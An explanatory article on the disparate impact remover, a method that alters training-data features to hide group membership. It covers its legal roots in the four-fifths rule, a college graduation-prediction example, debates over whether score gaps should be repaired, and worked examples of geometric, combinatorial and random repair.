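# The disparate impact remover: changing features to hide group membership, and who gains and loses

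## What the disparate impact remover is for

The disparate impact remover is a method of preparing data for training a prediction model. It changes recorded information about people, such as test scores or family income, so that it no longer shows which racial, ethnic or other group a person belongs to. The idea is that a model can hardly treat two groups differently if nothing in its data tells them apart. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proposed the method in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014). The name comes from American discrimination law, in which a selection process has a "disparate impact" when it looks neutral but has widely different outcomes for different groups.

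### A college that predicts degrees

American colleges use prediction models to help decide whom to admit, how to budget and which students to support. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, cite a survey of nearly 1,000 colleges and universities in which 89% reported some investment in such tools. They built several such models with data from the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, which followed a nationally representative sample of US students who were in tenth grade that year. They kept only the students who went on to a four-year college.

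The data included 27 features for each student, which are the recorded facts a model uses to make predictions. Among them were grades, native language, family composition, and the share of pupils at the student's high school who received free or reduced-price lunch. Each student also had a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The label was 1 if the student held at least a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school, and 0 otherwise.

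Training a model means giving a program the features and labels of past students and having it search for a rule that predicts the label from the features with few mistakes. The rule is called a classifier because it sorts each student into one of two classes, "will earn a degree" or "will not". A college would apply it to new students, whose labels aren't known yet. Gándara and colleagues imitated this by training on 80% of their students and testing the classifier on the other 20%, and they repeated this for 30 random splits of the data. The four common types of classifier they tried were about equally accurate, at 77% on average.

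That average covers everyone, but the classifiers performed better for some groups than for others. Race and ethnicity are protected attributes, which are characteristics on which the law or a model's user forbids discrimination. The table shows the results Gándara and colleagues report for the four largest racial and ethnic categories, using a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees.

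| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

### Why deleting race is not enough

Removing the race column from the data does not remove the disparity, because other columns contain much of the same information. In an invented example, a college uses a single feature, whether an applicant has a parent with a degree, and this is true of 60% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants. A classifier that predicts success for exactly the applicants who have such a parent will select the two groups at those same rates, even though its data does not include race.

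A feature that reveals the protected attribute in this way is a proxy. Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, name socioeconomic status, school district and neighborhood demographics as likely proxies. A college could delete these too, but it would soon run out of data, since grades and test scores also differ between groups. Most proxies also contain information besides group membership. Family income, for instance, is related to race, but it also affects whether a student can afford to stay enrolled. The remover is meant to take out the information about group membership and keep as much of the rest as possible.

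Two earlier studies that Gándara and colleagues summarize suggest that deleting race and similar attributes from a model's data achieves little. At a large US research university, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) found that racial disparities in dropout predictions largely persisted whether or not the model had access to these attributes. Bird and colleagues (2021), working with Virginia community colleges, found that leaving such attributes out changed accuracy by less than 1%. The Virginia result is weaker evidence because it concerns only accuracy, which could have stayed nearly the same either because proxies replaced the missing attributes or because those attributes had added nothing to begin with.

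### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

The Duke Power Company used intelligence test scores and high school diplomas to decide whom to hire, and both were closely related to race. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled the practice illegal, even though the company had not explicitly decided by race. Lawyers have since distinguished disparate treatment, which is intended or direct discrimination, from disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. Feldman and colleagues take the main lesson of the case to be that it makes no practical difference whether a decision-maker uses race itself or proxies with the same effect. Disparate impact is not automatically unlawful, because an employer can defend a hiring requirement by showing that the business needs it.

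How different do the outcomes have to be? Federal agencies gave a rough answer in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of disparate impact. Feldman and colleagues turned this four-fifths rule into a formula:

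disparate impact ratio = (selection rate of the disadvantaged group) ÷ (selection rate of the advantaged group)

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favorable prediction. Under the definition used here, a classifier has disparate impact if the selection rate of the disadvantaged group (the one with the lower rate) is at most 0.8 times that of the other group. In the college example, the classifier selects 60% of Black students, 61% of Hispanic students and 84% of White students. The ratio to the White rate is 60 ÷ 84 = 0.71 for Black students and 61 ÷ 84 = 0.73 for Hispanic students, so both count as disparate impact.

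The same calculation on the labels, the degrees students actually earned, gives ratios to White students of 0.78 for Black students and 0.88 for Hispanic students. So the classifier widened the gap already present in the historical record, and for Hispanic students it turned a ratio that satisfies the four-fifths rule into one that does not.

Computer scientists often treat this ratio as the legal test. Watkins and Chen (2024) object to this in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. The rule goes back to California guidance of 1972. According to one account from people involved, its drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the officials who enforced the guidelines could not carry one out, and they chose 80% as a compromise between those who favored 70% and those who favored 90%. The federal agencies described the rule as a "rule of thumb" for directing their attention to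 serious discrepancies and said they did not intend it as a legal definition.

A court instead asks which population is the right comparison, whether the difference is statistically significant, and whether the challenged practice caused it, and then hears the defense of business necessity. Significance matters because the ratio doesn't account for sample size. An employer who hires 3 of 5 women and 4 of 5 men has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, though hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer who hires 7,900 of 10,000 women and 9,800 of 10,000 men passes with a ratio of 0.81, though a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a 2021 case that Watkins and Chen cite, a federal court held that technically satisfying the four-fifths rule was not a sufficient defense.

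Watkins and Chen also point out that Feldman and colleagues' formula changed the rule by comparing each group's rate with the majority group's, whereas the guidelines use the highest rate of any group. The two versions agree only where the majority group has the highest rate. In the college data, Asian students have the highest rate, and using it for the comparison lowers the ratio for Black students from 0.71 to 0.67.

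The objection is correct about the law, but it applies more to the software that followed than to the original paper. Feldman and colleagues wrote that the Supreme Court has resisted any rigid formula, that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, and that their definition leaves out statistical significance. Some toolkits dropped these cautions. The documentation for one, Aequitas, describes any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair and extends the same band to error rates, where the rule never applied. Watkins and Chen see the same mistake when people present the remover as if changing the data until the ratio reaches 0.8 would settle a legal complaint. A college can reasonably use the ratio to track how far apart its selection rates are, but a score of 0.81 gives it no legal protection.

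In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, and the federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its regulations. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, or eliminate private and state-law claims of disparate impact.

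### Selection rates and error rates

The disparate impact ratio is one way to measure statistical parity, a more general standard that a classifier meets when it selects every group at the same rate. The college classifier's selection rates for White and Black students differ by 24 percentage points. Statistical parity doesn't depend on who actually earned a degree. Two other standards do, and each concerns one kind of mistake.

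A false negative is a graduate who the classifier predicted would fail. Equal opportunity holds when false negatives are equally common among the graduates of every group. In the college data, they make up 19% of Black graduates and 12% of White graduates. If the college uses the predictions to decide whom to admit, it wrongly turns these people away.

A false positive is a student who the classifier predicted would graduate but who did not. Predictive equality holds when false positives are equally common among the non-graduates of every group. The difference is much larger here, with the classifier wrongly predicting graduation for 65% of White non-graduates and 33% of Black non-graduates. Overall, the classifier wrongly predicts graduation more often for White and Asian students than for Black and Hispanic students, and it wrongly predicts failure to graduate less often for them.

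Improving a classifier on one of these standards does not necessarily improve it on the others. A classifier that made no mistakes would have false negative and false positive rates of zero in every group, so it would satisfy equal opportunity and predictive equality. It would still select 72% of White students and 56% of Black students, because those are the shares that earned degrees, and its disparate impact ratio would be 0.78. To reach statistical parity, it would have to misclassify some students. The disparate impact remover aims at statistical parity, so users have to check how it affects the two error rates.

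### Before, during or after training

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) describes three points at which someone can intervene to narrow these gaps. Pre-processing alters the training data. In-processing builds a fairness requirement into training, for example by penalizing the model when its selection rates differ between groups. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's output, for example by changing the score a student needs to count as a likely graduate. Gándara and colleagues tested two pre-processing and two in-processing methods. They left out post-processing, partly because changing a prediction after the model has made it tends to be more controversial and they thought colleges were less likely to do it.

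The disparate impact remover is a pre-processing method. Reweighting, another pre-processing method, gives some past students, such as Black students who earned degrees, more influence on the training but leaves their features unchanged. Other researchers had proposed changing the labels. Feldman and colleagues kept the labels and changed the features, to preserve as much predictive ability as they could. The result is a dataset, so a college can train any type of classifier on it.

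"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" explains the aim with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice runs an algorithm that makes decisions about people, and she truthfully says that it does not use race. Bob has to check whether it might have a disparate impact, but he can see only the data, not the algorithm. If he cannot predict anyone's race from the remaining features, then the algorithm cannot be relying on race through proxies. The repair is meant to prevent such predictions by giving the same feature value to people who hold the same rank within their own groups.

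More than a decade later, the method is still available. AIF360, a free fairness toolkit from IBM, includes it with a setting from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair). Watkins and Chen counted nearly 179,000 downloads of that toolkit by February 2022 and report that many of the other popular toolkits also offer the remover. Oldfield and colleagues included it among the four methods in their 2025 system for comparing pre-processing techniques.

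The disparate impact remover can help one group at another's expense, because it may lower a student's recorded values as well as raise them, and the classifier then judges the student by the new values. When a college pools several racial groups into one "advantaged" and one "disadvantaged" category, equal selection rates for the two categories can also hide unequal rates for the groups inside them.

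## Deciding whether to repair, and which features

Before a college changes any values, it needs to know whether its features reveal race, because if they don't, there is nothing to remove. It also needs to decide whether it should remove the differences it finds between groups, and it can base that decision only partly on the data.

### Guessing the group from the features

In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob tries to guess each person's race from the other features. Feldman and colleagues score him by his balanced error rate, the average of his error rates in the two groups:

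balanced error rate = ½ × (share of the disadvantaged group he guesses is advantaged + share of the advantaged group he guesses is disadvantaged)

The averaging matters because groups differ in size. If 90% of applicants are White and Bob guesses "White" every time, he is wrong about only 10% of applicants, even though he ignores their features. His balanced error rate is ½ × (100% + 0%) = 0.5, the same as he would expect from tossing a coin. A rate of 0 means the features reveal everyone's group.

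Feldman and colleagues linked this rate to the four-fifths rule through a deliberately crude way of guessing. Suppose a classifier selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share *s* of the advantaged group. Bob guesses that everyone it selects is advantaged and everyone it rejects is disadvantaged. He is then wrong about the disadvantaged people it selects (a share β) and the advantaged people it rejects (a share 1 − *s*), so

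balanced error rate = (β + 1 − *s*) ÷ 2

If the classifier breaks the four-fifths rule, β ÷ *s* is at most 0.8, which means that *s* is at least 1.25β. Bob's error is largest when *s* is as small as possible, and putting in 1.25β gives

balanced error rate ≤ (β + 1 − 1.25β) ÷ 2 = 1/2 − β/8

If the selection rates are 0.4 and 0.5, their ratio is exactly 0.8. Bob is wrong about 40% of the disadvantaged group and 50% of the advantaged group, so his average error rate is 0.45. This matches the formula, which gives 1/2 − 0.4/8 = 0.45.

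The classifier used only the features, so any information about race in its decisions was already in them. So if nobody can guess the group from the features with a balanced error rate of 1/2 − β/8 or lower, no classifier that uses those features and selects a share β of the disadvantaged group can break the rule. Bob could not certify the earlier example, in which 60% of White and 35% of Black applicants have a parent with a degree. If he guesses "White" for applicants who have such a parent and "Black" for the rest, he is wrong about 35% of Black and 40% of White applicants. His balanced error rate is 0.375, which is below the threshold of 0.456 for β = 0.35.

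Features that fail the test make disparate impact possible but not certain. Feldman and colleagues prove that it is possible by constructing a classifier that selects exactly the people Bob guesses are advantaged, but no college would set out to train such a classifier. They also tried the test on data about German credit applicants, American incomes and a firefighters' promotion exam, using the original and 20 repaired versions of each dataset. The classifiers they trained on data that passed had ratios above 0.8, except in a few cases very close to the threshold, which they attribute to error in estimating β. Some classifiers trained on data that failed also had acceptable ratios.

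### Limits of the test

The test is weak when β is small. A scholarship that goes to 4% of one group and 5% of another has the same ratio of 0.8 as the example above, but Bob's balanced error rate is 0.495. With a few thousand applicants, he could hardly distinguish that from the 0.5 of random guessing. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and not hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect.

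*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) makes the limit exact. Let *d* be the largest difference in selection rates that any rule based on the features could produce between the two groups (the total variation distance). The lowest possible balanced error rate for guessing group membership from the features is then ½ × (1 − *d*). A classifier that selects a share β of the disadvantaged group has a disparate impact ratio of at least β ÷ (β + *d*). If *d* is 0.1, the lowest possible error rate is 0.45. A classifier that selects 40% of the disadvantaged group from these features has a ratio of at least 0.8, but one that selects 5% could have a ratio of 0.33, by selecting 15% of the other group. Feldman and colleagues estimate β from the data, but a college that plans to select far fewer students than earned degrees in the past should use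 its planned rate instead.

The other weakness is that the certificate assumes the best possible guesser, and Bob can't know that he has it. Suppose that half of each group went to private school and half of each group lives in a city, but that in one group all the private-school students live in the city and in the other none do. A guesser that looks at one feature at a time will do no better than chance, although the two features together reveal the group perfectly. So a guesser that succeeds on people it was not trained on proves that the features reveal the group, but a failure may only mean that the guesser was poor. Feldman and colleagues adapted a standard classifier, the support vector machine, to minimize the balanced error rate, and they note that better classifiers make the test more sensitive. A college should try several strong classifiers and go by the lowest error rate.

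### What a gap in test scores means

A college shouldn't necessarily change test scores just because they reveal race. Suppose that, at every rank within their groups, White applicants score 100 points higher than Black applicants. The test may understate what Black applicants can do. It may measure their preparation correctly, but the preparation may differ because of unjust differences in schooling. Or the gap may be a real difference that the college has good reason to consider. A full repair changes the scores in the same way whichever explanation is correct. If it moves both groups to the midpoint, it adds 50 points to every Black applicant's score and subtracts 50 from every White applicant's.

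The most influential account of this choice is *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). Friedler and Venkatasubramanian also helped propose the remover. The paper distinguishes the qualities a college would like to judge, such as ability or perseverance, from the measurements it actually has, such as SAT scores and grades. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so the college has to assume how the measurements relate to them. Friedler and colleagues call such assumptions worldviews and name two. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the measurements are essentially accurate. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying qualities, so a large gap in scores must come from the measurement.

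Suppose a White applicant scored 1200 and a Black applicant scored 1120. The repair changes their scores to 1150 and 1170, which reverses their order. If the groups are equally prepared and the test scores Black applicants 100 points too low, the Black applicant should have scored 1220, and the repair corrects their order. If the original scores were accurate, the repair ranks the less prepared applicant higher.

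If instead 60 of the 100 points are measurement error and 40 are real, the Black applicant should have scored 1180 and still ranked second, but the repair removes all 100 points and reverses the order. Friedler and colleagues accept that equalizing the groups in such a case discriminates against the group that really performs better. Their guarantee that equalizing avoids discrimination holds only if the groups are in fact equal.

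The cited research on test scores found that SAT verbal questions function differently for African American test-takers. This is a reason to suspect some measurement error in the verbal scores, but it is much weaker support for treating the entire gap as error or for extending the conclusion to mathematics scores and grades.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, work out what each assumption requires of a classifier. They hold that the gap in selection rates should be no larger than the gap in the quality that really matters. This leads to statistical parity, the remover's goal, if the groups are equal, and to equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates if the measurements are accurate.

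The college classifier described earlier violates this principle on either view. It selected White students at a rate 24 percentage points higher than Black students, while the gap in degrees was 16 points. Someone who trusts the record of degrees would want the selection gap cut to no more than 16 points, and someone who thinks the groups are equal would want no gap. Yeom and Tschantz consider both pure worldviews unlikely to hold in practice. They propose a range of intermediate ones, which require the user to supply a number for how biased they believe the data to be.

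### Past injustice

Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to mean that the groups differ when they apply, but the college should treat them as equal because the causes were outside the applicants' control. They treat the two readings as one because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that the moral justifications differ. They distinguish measurement bias, which distorts the record of what people can do, from "life's bias", which affects how far people develop the potential they were born with. Life's bias can leave an applicant with a low but accurate score, for example because their school offered no advanced mathematics.

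The argument for correcting both biased measurements and the effects of unequal influences on people's lives is that people are responsible for neither. Hertweck and colleagues qualify this argument because not every influence on a person's abilities is unjust. Some philosophers hold, for example, that parents who read to their children do no wrong even though the children gain an advantage. A more careful rule would require statistical parity when the groups have equal potential and either the measurement is biased or the influences on their lives were unjust. Hertweck and colleagues give two counterexamples even to this rule, and conclude that whether the differences in the features are just is not enough to decide whether to require parity.

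The rule doesn't account for what the college will do with the prediction. Raising the score of an applicant from a poor school may offset an unfair disadvantage in admissions, but if the college is choosing whom to tutor, the same change may hide the student's need for help, because the repair alters the record and not the student's preparation.

### The case against repair

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object that the claim that measurement distorts underlying qualities rests on an assumption nobody can check, because nobody can observe those qualities. In their view, the remedy for a bad measurement is a better measurement, not making the groups look alike. Where groups really differ in the outcome, equal selection rates reduce accuracy, and Poe and El Mestari want researchers to say so openly instead of calling the true figures biased.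 They say they take no side on whether equal outcomes are worth the loss of accuracy.

They also ran the remover on three artificial datasets. In each, full repair reduced their measure of the difference between groups from over 2,300 to under 5, but it also moved the data further from the original than any other method they tried. They infer a loss of accuracy from that distance and don't report any classifier's accuracy. In one dataset, half of each group had favorable outcomes, yet the remover changed the feature just as thoroughly, because the repair depends only on whether the feature's values differ between groups.

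It is reasonable to expect a college that repairs its data to say which assumption it is making, but the assumption that scores are accurate is no easier to check. If a test understates one group's ability, even a representative sample of its scores will understate it too. The college can compare the graduation rates of students from different groups who had the same score, though money troubles or a hostile campus can also affect graduation. Such evidence can make one worldview more plausible for a particular feature, and the college need not adopt the same worldview for every feature.

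### Exempting features that have a justification

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied to its graduate programs, so the women's admission rate was 0.78 times the men's. Women tended to apply to departments that admitted a smaller share of applicants, and within departments admissions were slightly biased in favor of women. *Interventional Fairness* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) uses the case to show why a user might exempt a feature. An applicant's choice of department is related to gender, but most people would think it fair for admissions to depend on that choice.

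Causal methods make this idea precise with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The analyst then decides which routes from race or gender to the prediction are acceptable. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, describe two attitudes. A skeptic objects to every route unless it passes through a "resolving variable", a feature whose dependence on the protected attribute people accept as non-discriminatory. A benevolent observer accepts every route unless it passes through a feature that someone has labeled a proxy. The skeptic would therefore repair test scores unless the college can justify them, while the benevolent observer would leave them alone unless someone shows what is wrong with them.

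Salimi and colleagues don't require a complete diagram. Users only have to sort the features into admissible and inadmissible ones. They also show how equal selection rates can be misleading, using an invented college with two departments. One admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, and the other does the reverse. Most applicants of each sex apply to the department that is less likely to admit them, so the college admits 32% of each sex overall. The ratio of the two rates is 1, even though both departments base their decisions on hobbies that track gender.

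To sort its features, a college could use a legal test from Prince and Schwarcz, described in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), under which a feature is a suspect proxy if it predicts the outcome because of its association with the protected characteristic. A zip code that predicts graduation only because it indicates race would be suspect, while family income is easier to defend because it has an effect of its own. But the college often cannot tell from the data which kind a feature is. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that different causal diagrams can produce identical data, so no statistical test of the data alone can determine in general whether a prediction depends on race in a way the user has not accepted.

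A user can exempt a feature from the remover simply by leaving that column unchanged, but a classifier can then still use what the column reveals about race. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) shows how much racial disparity can remain when features that reveal race are left unchanged. Barach trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, and treated a predicted income above $50,000 as a decision to advance a job applicant. The disparate impact ratio for race was 0.386. He then gave everyone the same values for the variables that recorded sex, race and being over 40, and replaced each decision that changed as a result. The ratio rose to 0.582, still well short of 0.80.

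After that correction, only the "merit" features could separate the applicants: education, weekly working hours and type of employer. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to the fact that education and hours are related to the protected attributes. The corrected ratio is close to the ratio of 0.60 in the income data, where 15.3% of non-white people and 25.4% of white people earned over $50,000. The classifier had originally approved 12.8% of applicants. The correction changed 8.0% of all decisions, but only 0.9% went from rejection to approval, so about 7.1% must have gone from approval to rejection.

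The same mechanism applies to a college, but the effect may differ in size because Barach did not use the disparate impact remover and his classifier had direct access to race and sex. A college that repairs its other features but exempts grades and test scores may still have unequal selection rates, and would then have to defend the remaining gap or reconsider the exemptions.

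## How the repair changes feature values

Once a college has chosen the features to repair, the disparate impact remover changes them one column at a time. It gives the same value to people who hold the same rank in their respective groups. This is called quantile repair because a quantile is the value at a given rank, such as the score that 80% of a group falls at or below.

### Ten people and a pass mark

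Suppose five people from group A and five from group B take a test. The remover first ranks each person within their own group. At each rank, it takes the median of the groups' scores, which in this example is the midpoint, and gives that value to everyone at that rank. The third-lowest scores are 70 in group A and 55 in group B, so both people receive 62.5. The last two columns of the table show a half repair, which moves each score halfway to the median for its rank.

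| Rank, from lowest | Group A | Group B | Full repair, both groups | Half repair, A | Half repair, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 45 | 52.5 | 56.25 | 48.75 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 62.5 | 66.25 | 58.75 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 65 |
| 5 | 90 | 75 | 82.5 | 86.25 | 78.75 |

If the pass mark is 64, three people from group A and one from group B pass on their original scores. After the full repair, two pass from each group. The person in group A who scored 70 now has 62.5 and fails, and the person in group B who scored 60 now has 70 and passes. With a pass mark of 72, however, group A's passes fall from two to one and group B's stay at one, so the rates become equal only because someone in group A now fails.

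Each group includes someone who scored 60. The repair lowers that score to 52.5 in group A, where it was second from the bottom, and raises it to 70 in group B, where it was second from the top. So hiding group membership requires data on each person's group, and the college will need the same data for every new applicant.

The repair keeps people in the same order within their group. Feldman and colleagues wanted this property, which they call strong rank preservation, so that an algorithm could still choose stronger applicants over weaker ones. They also point out that the groups don't have to be racial. Under the Texas rule that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas, students compete with others at their own school, and which school they attend correlates with race.

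### The formula and the target distribution

The full repair is a single formula:

ȳ = F_A⁻¹(F_x(y))

Here *y* is a person's original value, *x* is their group, and ȳ is the repaired value. The function F_x turns a value into a rank, which is the share of group *x* with that value or a lower one. The function F_A⁻¹ turns a rank back into a value using the target distribution, the common distribution to which the repair moves every group. The A in the formula stands for this target distribution, not for group A in the example. The person in group B who scored 60 has the fourth-lowest of five scores, so F_x(60) is 0.8, and the target value at rank 0.8 is 70.

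The repair matches the groups' whole distributions, not only their averages. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented SAT scores where women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100 and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair moves both groups to a distribution with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with the average score for his group gains 75 points, a man two standard deviations above that average gains 125 (from 500 to 625), and a man two standard deviations below it gains only 25 (from 300 to 325).

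If the repair only made the averages equal, women's scores would still be more spread out than men's, and a very high or very low score would still suggest that the test-taker was a woman. This weakness affects linear correlation removal, which subtracts from each feature the part that a straight-line fit predicts from group membership.

### Why the target is a median

Feldman and colleagues chose the target that changes the data least, as measured by the earthmover distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved multiplied by the distance it moves. For scores on a single scale, the plan that takes the least work moves the lowest score to the lowest, the second-lowest to the second-lowest, and so on, so the earthmover distance is the average gap between scores at the same rank. Between groups A and B the gaps are 10, 15, 15, 20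 and 15 points, so the distance is 15.

The best target at each rank is then the number with the smallest total distance from the groups' scores, which is their median. If three groups have scores of 50, 60 and 90 at some rank, moving them all to 60 takes 10 + 0 + 30 = 40 points of movement. A target of 61 would move the group at 90 one point less, but each of the other two groups one point more. Moving them all to the mean, about 66.7, would take about 46.7 points. Every group's scores rise with rank, so the medians do too, and people keep their order within their group.

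With two groups, this argument does not determine a single target. At the third rank, where the scores are 70 and 55, the total movement is 15 points whether the target is 55, 70 or anything in between. All of these targets produce equal pass rates, but the number of people who pass depends on the target. With a pass mark of 64, three people in each group pass if both groups move to group A's original scores, two if they move to the midpoint, and one if they move to group B's original scores.

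The choice of target matters most when the pass mark is already fixed, as in the firefighters' exam that Feldman and colleagues studied, where a combined score of 70% made a candidate eligible for promotion. It matters less when a college trains a new classifier on the repaired scores, because training sets a new cutoff to fit those scores.

The median also gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. Del Barrio and colleagues instead weight the target by group size. If group A makes up 80% of the applicants, the target at the third rank is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 55 = 67, so the person from group A loses 3 points and the person from group B gains 12. In the example, three people in each group would then pass at 64. This rule minimizes the weighted average of the squared movements. Squaring means that different targets no longer tie, because one long movement adds more to the average than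 two short ones covering the same total distance.

Del Barrio and colleagues chose this target to limit the loss of accuracy. They compare the best classifier trained on repaired data with the best one that can use both the original features and the protected attribute. If the chance of success changes gradually with the features, the extra errors from using repaired data cannot exceed a limit that grows with the weighted squared movement. The target that minimizes the movement therefore also minimizes this limit. They present this only as a guideline, because the actual loss can be below the limit and another target could lose less accuracy on a particular dataset.

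*Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) applies the same kind of weighted target to a model's output scores instead of its input features. It proves that the distributions between no repair and full repair are also weighted averages of this type.

### Partial repair

A full repair is likely to make a classifier less accurate, so Feldman and colleagues also defined two kinds of partial repair. The repair level, λ, controls both and ranges from 0 to 1.

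Geometric repair moves each value a share λ of the distance to its target:

partly repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

At λ = 0.5, three people from group A and two from group B pass the mark of 64. The person from group A who scored 70 now has 66.25 and still passes, and the person from group B who scored 60 now has 65, which passes. At this mark, group B gains a pass and nobody loses one, though the pass rates remain unequal. Geometric repair preserves rank because the original and target values both rise with rank, so any weighted average of them does too. It also moves each group exactly a fraction λ of the full earthmover distance.

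Combinatorial repair measures how far to move a value in places rather than points. At a given rank, it sorts the groups' values and moves a person's value a fraction λ of the places toward the median. The result is always a value that some group already has at that rank. With nine groups and λ = 0.5, the median is the fifth value, so a value in ninth place moves to seventh, and one in seventh place moves to sixth.

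This can reverse people's order within a group. Suppose a student has 60, the highest of the nine groups' values at her rank, and the next two values are 59 and 58. She moves from ninth place, counting from the lowest, to seventh and gets 58. A member of her group one rank higher has 61. At his rank, two other groups have 62 and 63, and the highest of the remaining six has 45. He moves from seventh place to sixth, so he gets 45 and falls behind her.

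Feldman and colleagues conjectured that the data become steadily fairer as the combinatorial repair level rises. In their experiments, combinatorial and geometric repair gave similar disparate impact ratios and similar accuracy. Since the two performed similarly, rank preservation is a good reason to prefer geometric repair.

Geometric repair has its own weakness, which del Barrio and colleagues show with two groups whose values do not overlap. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly from 400 to 410 and the other's from 600 to 610. At λ = 0.95, the first group's scores run from 495 to 505 and the second's from 505 to 515. The groups are now close together, but anyone who knows that the boundary is 505 can still tell them apart perfectly. The scores overlap only when λ rises above 0.95.

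This happens because the earthmover distance depends on how far apart the groups' values are, while someone can use even slight differences to guess a person's group. In the ten-person example, a score of 60 could belong to either group before the repair. After the half repair, no score occurs in both groups, so someone who memorized the ten scores would always guess correctly. The effect is much milder with thousands of people and overlapping scores, but a repair level of 0.5 does not mean that half the information about the group is gone.

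Del Barrio and colleagues propose a random repair instead. Each person receives the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original one. Any rule that uses only the resulting data selects the two groups at rates that differ by at most 1 − λ, so λ = 0.95 guarantees a gap of at most 5 percentage points. A given classifier's error rate on this data is a weighted average of its error rates on the original and the fully repaired data.

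The drawback is that the value a person gets depends on chance. In group B, the person who scored 55 might rise to 62.5 while the person who scored 60 stays at 60. A college would find that hard to defend to the applicant who scored 60, even though this repair gives a better guarantee about group rates than geometric repair does.

### Unequal and small groups

The formula requires a value at every rank in every group. The groups in the ten-person example are equal in size, but real groups differ. Feldman and colleagues therefore based the number of buckets on the size of the smallest group and divided each group into that many. They found the median value in each bucket, then took the median of those values across the groups' corresponding buckets.

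If a college has 1,000 White students and 20 Native American students, there are 20 steps, and each covers 50 White students. A full repair gives all 50 the same value, which erases any differences the test had measured among them. Each step also depends heavily on one Native American student's score. If one of the 20 had scored 40 points higher without changing rank, and the target is the midpoint, the repaired scores of the 50 White students at that step would each be 20 points higher.

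Finer groups make this worse. But when Feldman and colleagues repaired the Adult census data for race and gender together, dividing people into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women, accuracy fell about as much as it had for race alone or gender alone, whichever loss was larger. They attribute this partly to the size of the dataset, which has 48,842 people, so every subgroup is reasonably large. A college with a few thousand applicants would have much smaller subgroups.

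Del Barrio and colleagues found that when group sizes differ, the repaired groups may not match if each person receives exactly one new value. Suppose one group has scores of 40 and 60 and another has 50, 60 and 90. The person with 40 makes up the bottom half of the first group, so they are matched with the bottom half of the second, which is the person with 50 and half of the person with 60. Each person then moves to the midpoint between their own score and their match's, or to a weighted average of the midpoints if they have two matches. The first group's scores become about 46.7 and 70 and the second group's become 45, 55 and 75, so the groups still have no score in common.

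Their solution is to split people into weighted records. The person with a score of 40 becomes two records, one with a score of 45 and two thirds of the weight, the other with a score of 50 and one third. Splitting everyone this way gives the two groups exactly the same distribution of scores. That works for training, since most classifiers can handle weighted records, but a college has to make one decision about each applicant.

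### Ties and yes/no features

Quantile repair also relies on people having different values for a feature. Many columns contain large ties, and a yes/no feature consists almost entirely of ties. In the earlier invented example, if a column records having a parent with a degree as 1 and not having one as 0, 60% of White applicants are tied at 1 and 40% at 0. Among Black applicants, 35% are tied at 1 and 65% at 0.

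Keeping each block together leaves the repair incomplete. Blocks of those sizes can form the same distribution in both groups only if every applicant receives the same value, which would make the feature useless.

The alternative is to split the blocks. If the target is the midpoint, the lowest 40% of each group receives 0, the next 25% receives 0.5, and the top 35% receives 1. Of every 100 White applicants, 60 have a parent with a degree, and 25 of those 60 must drop from 1 to 0.5. Of every 100 Black applicants, 65 have no such parent, and 25 of those 65 must rise from 0 to 0.5. The data give no basis for choosing which 25, so the software must choose arbitrarily, and two applicants with identical records can receive different values.

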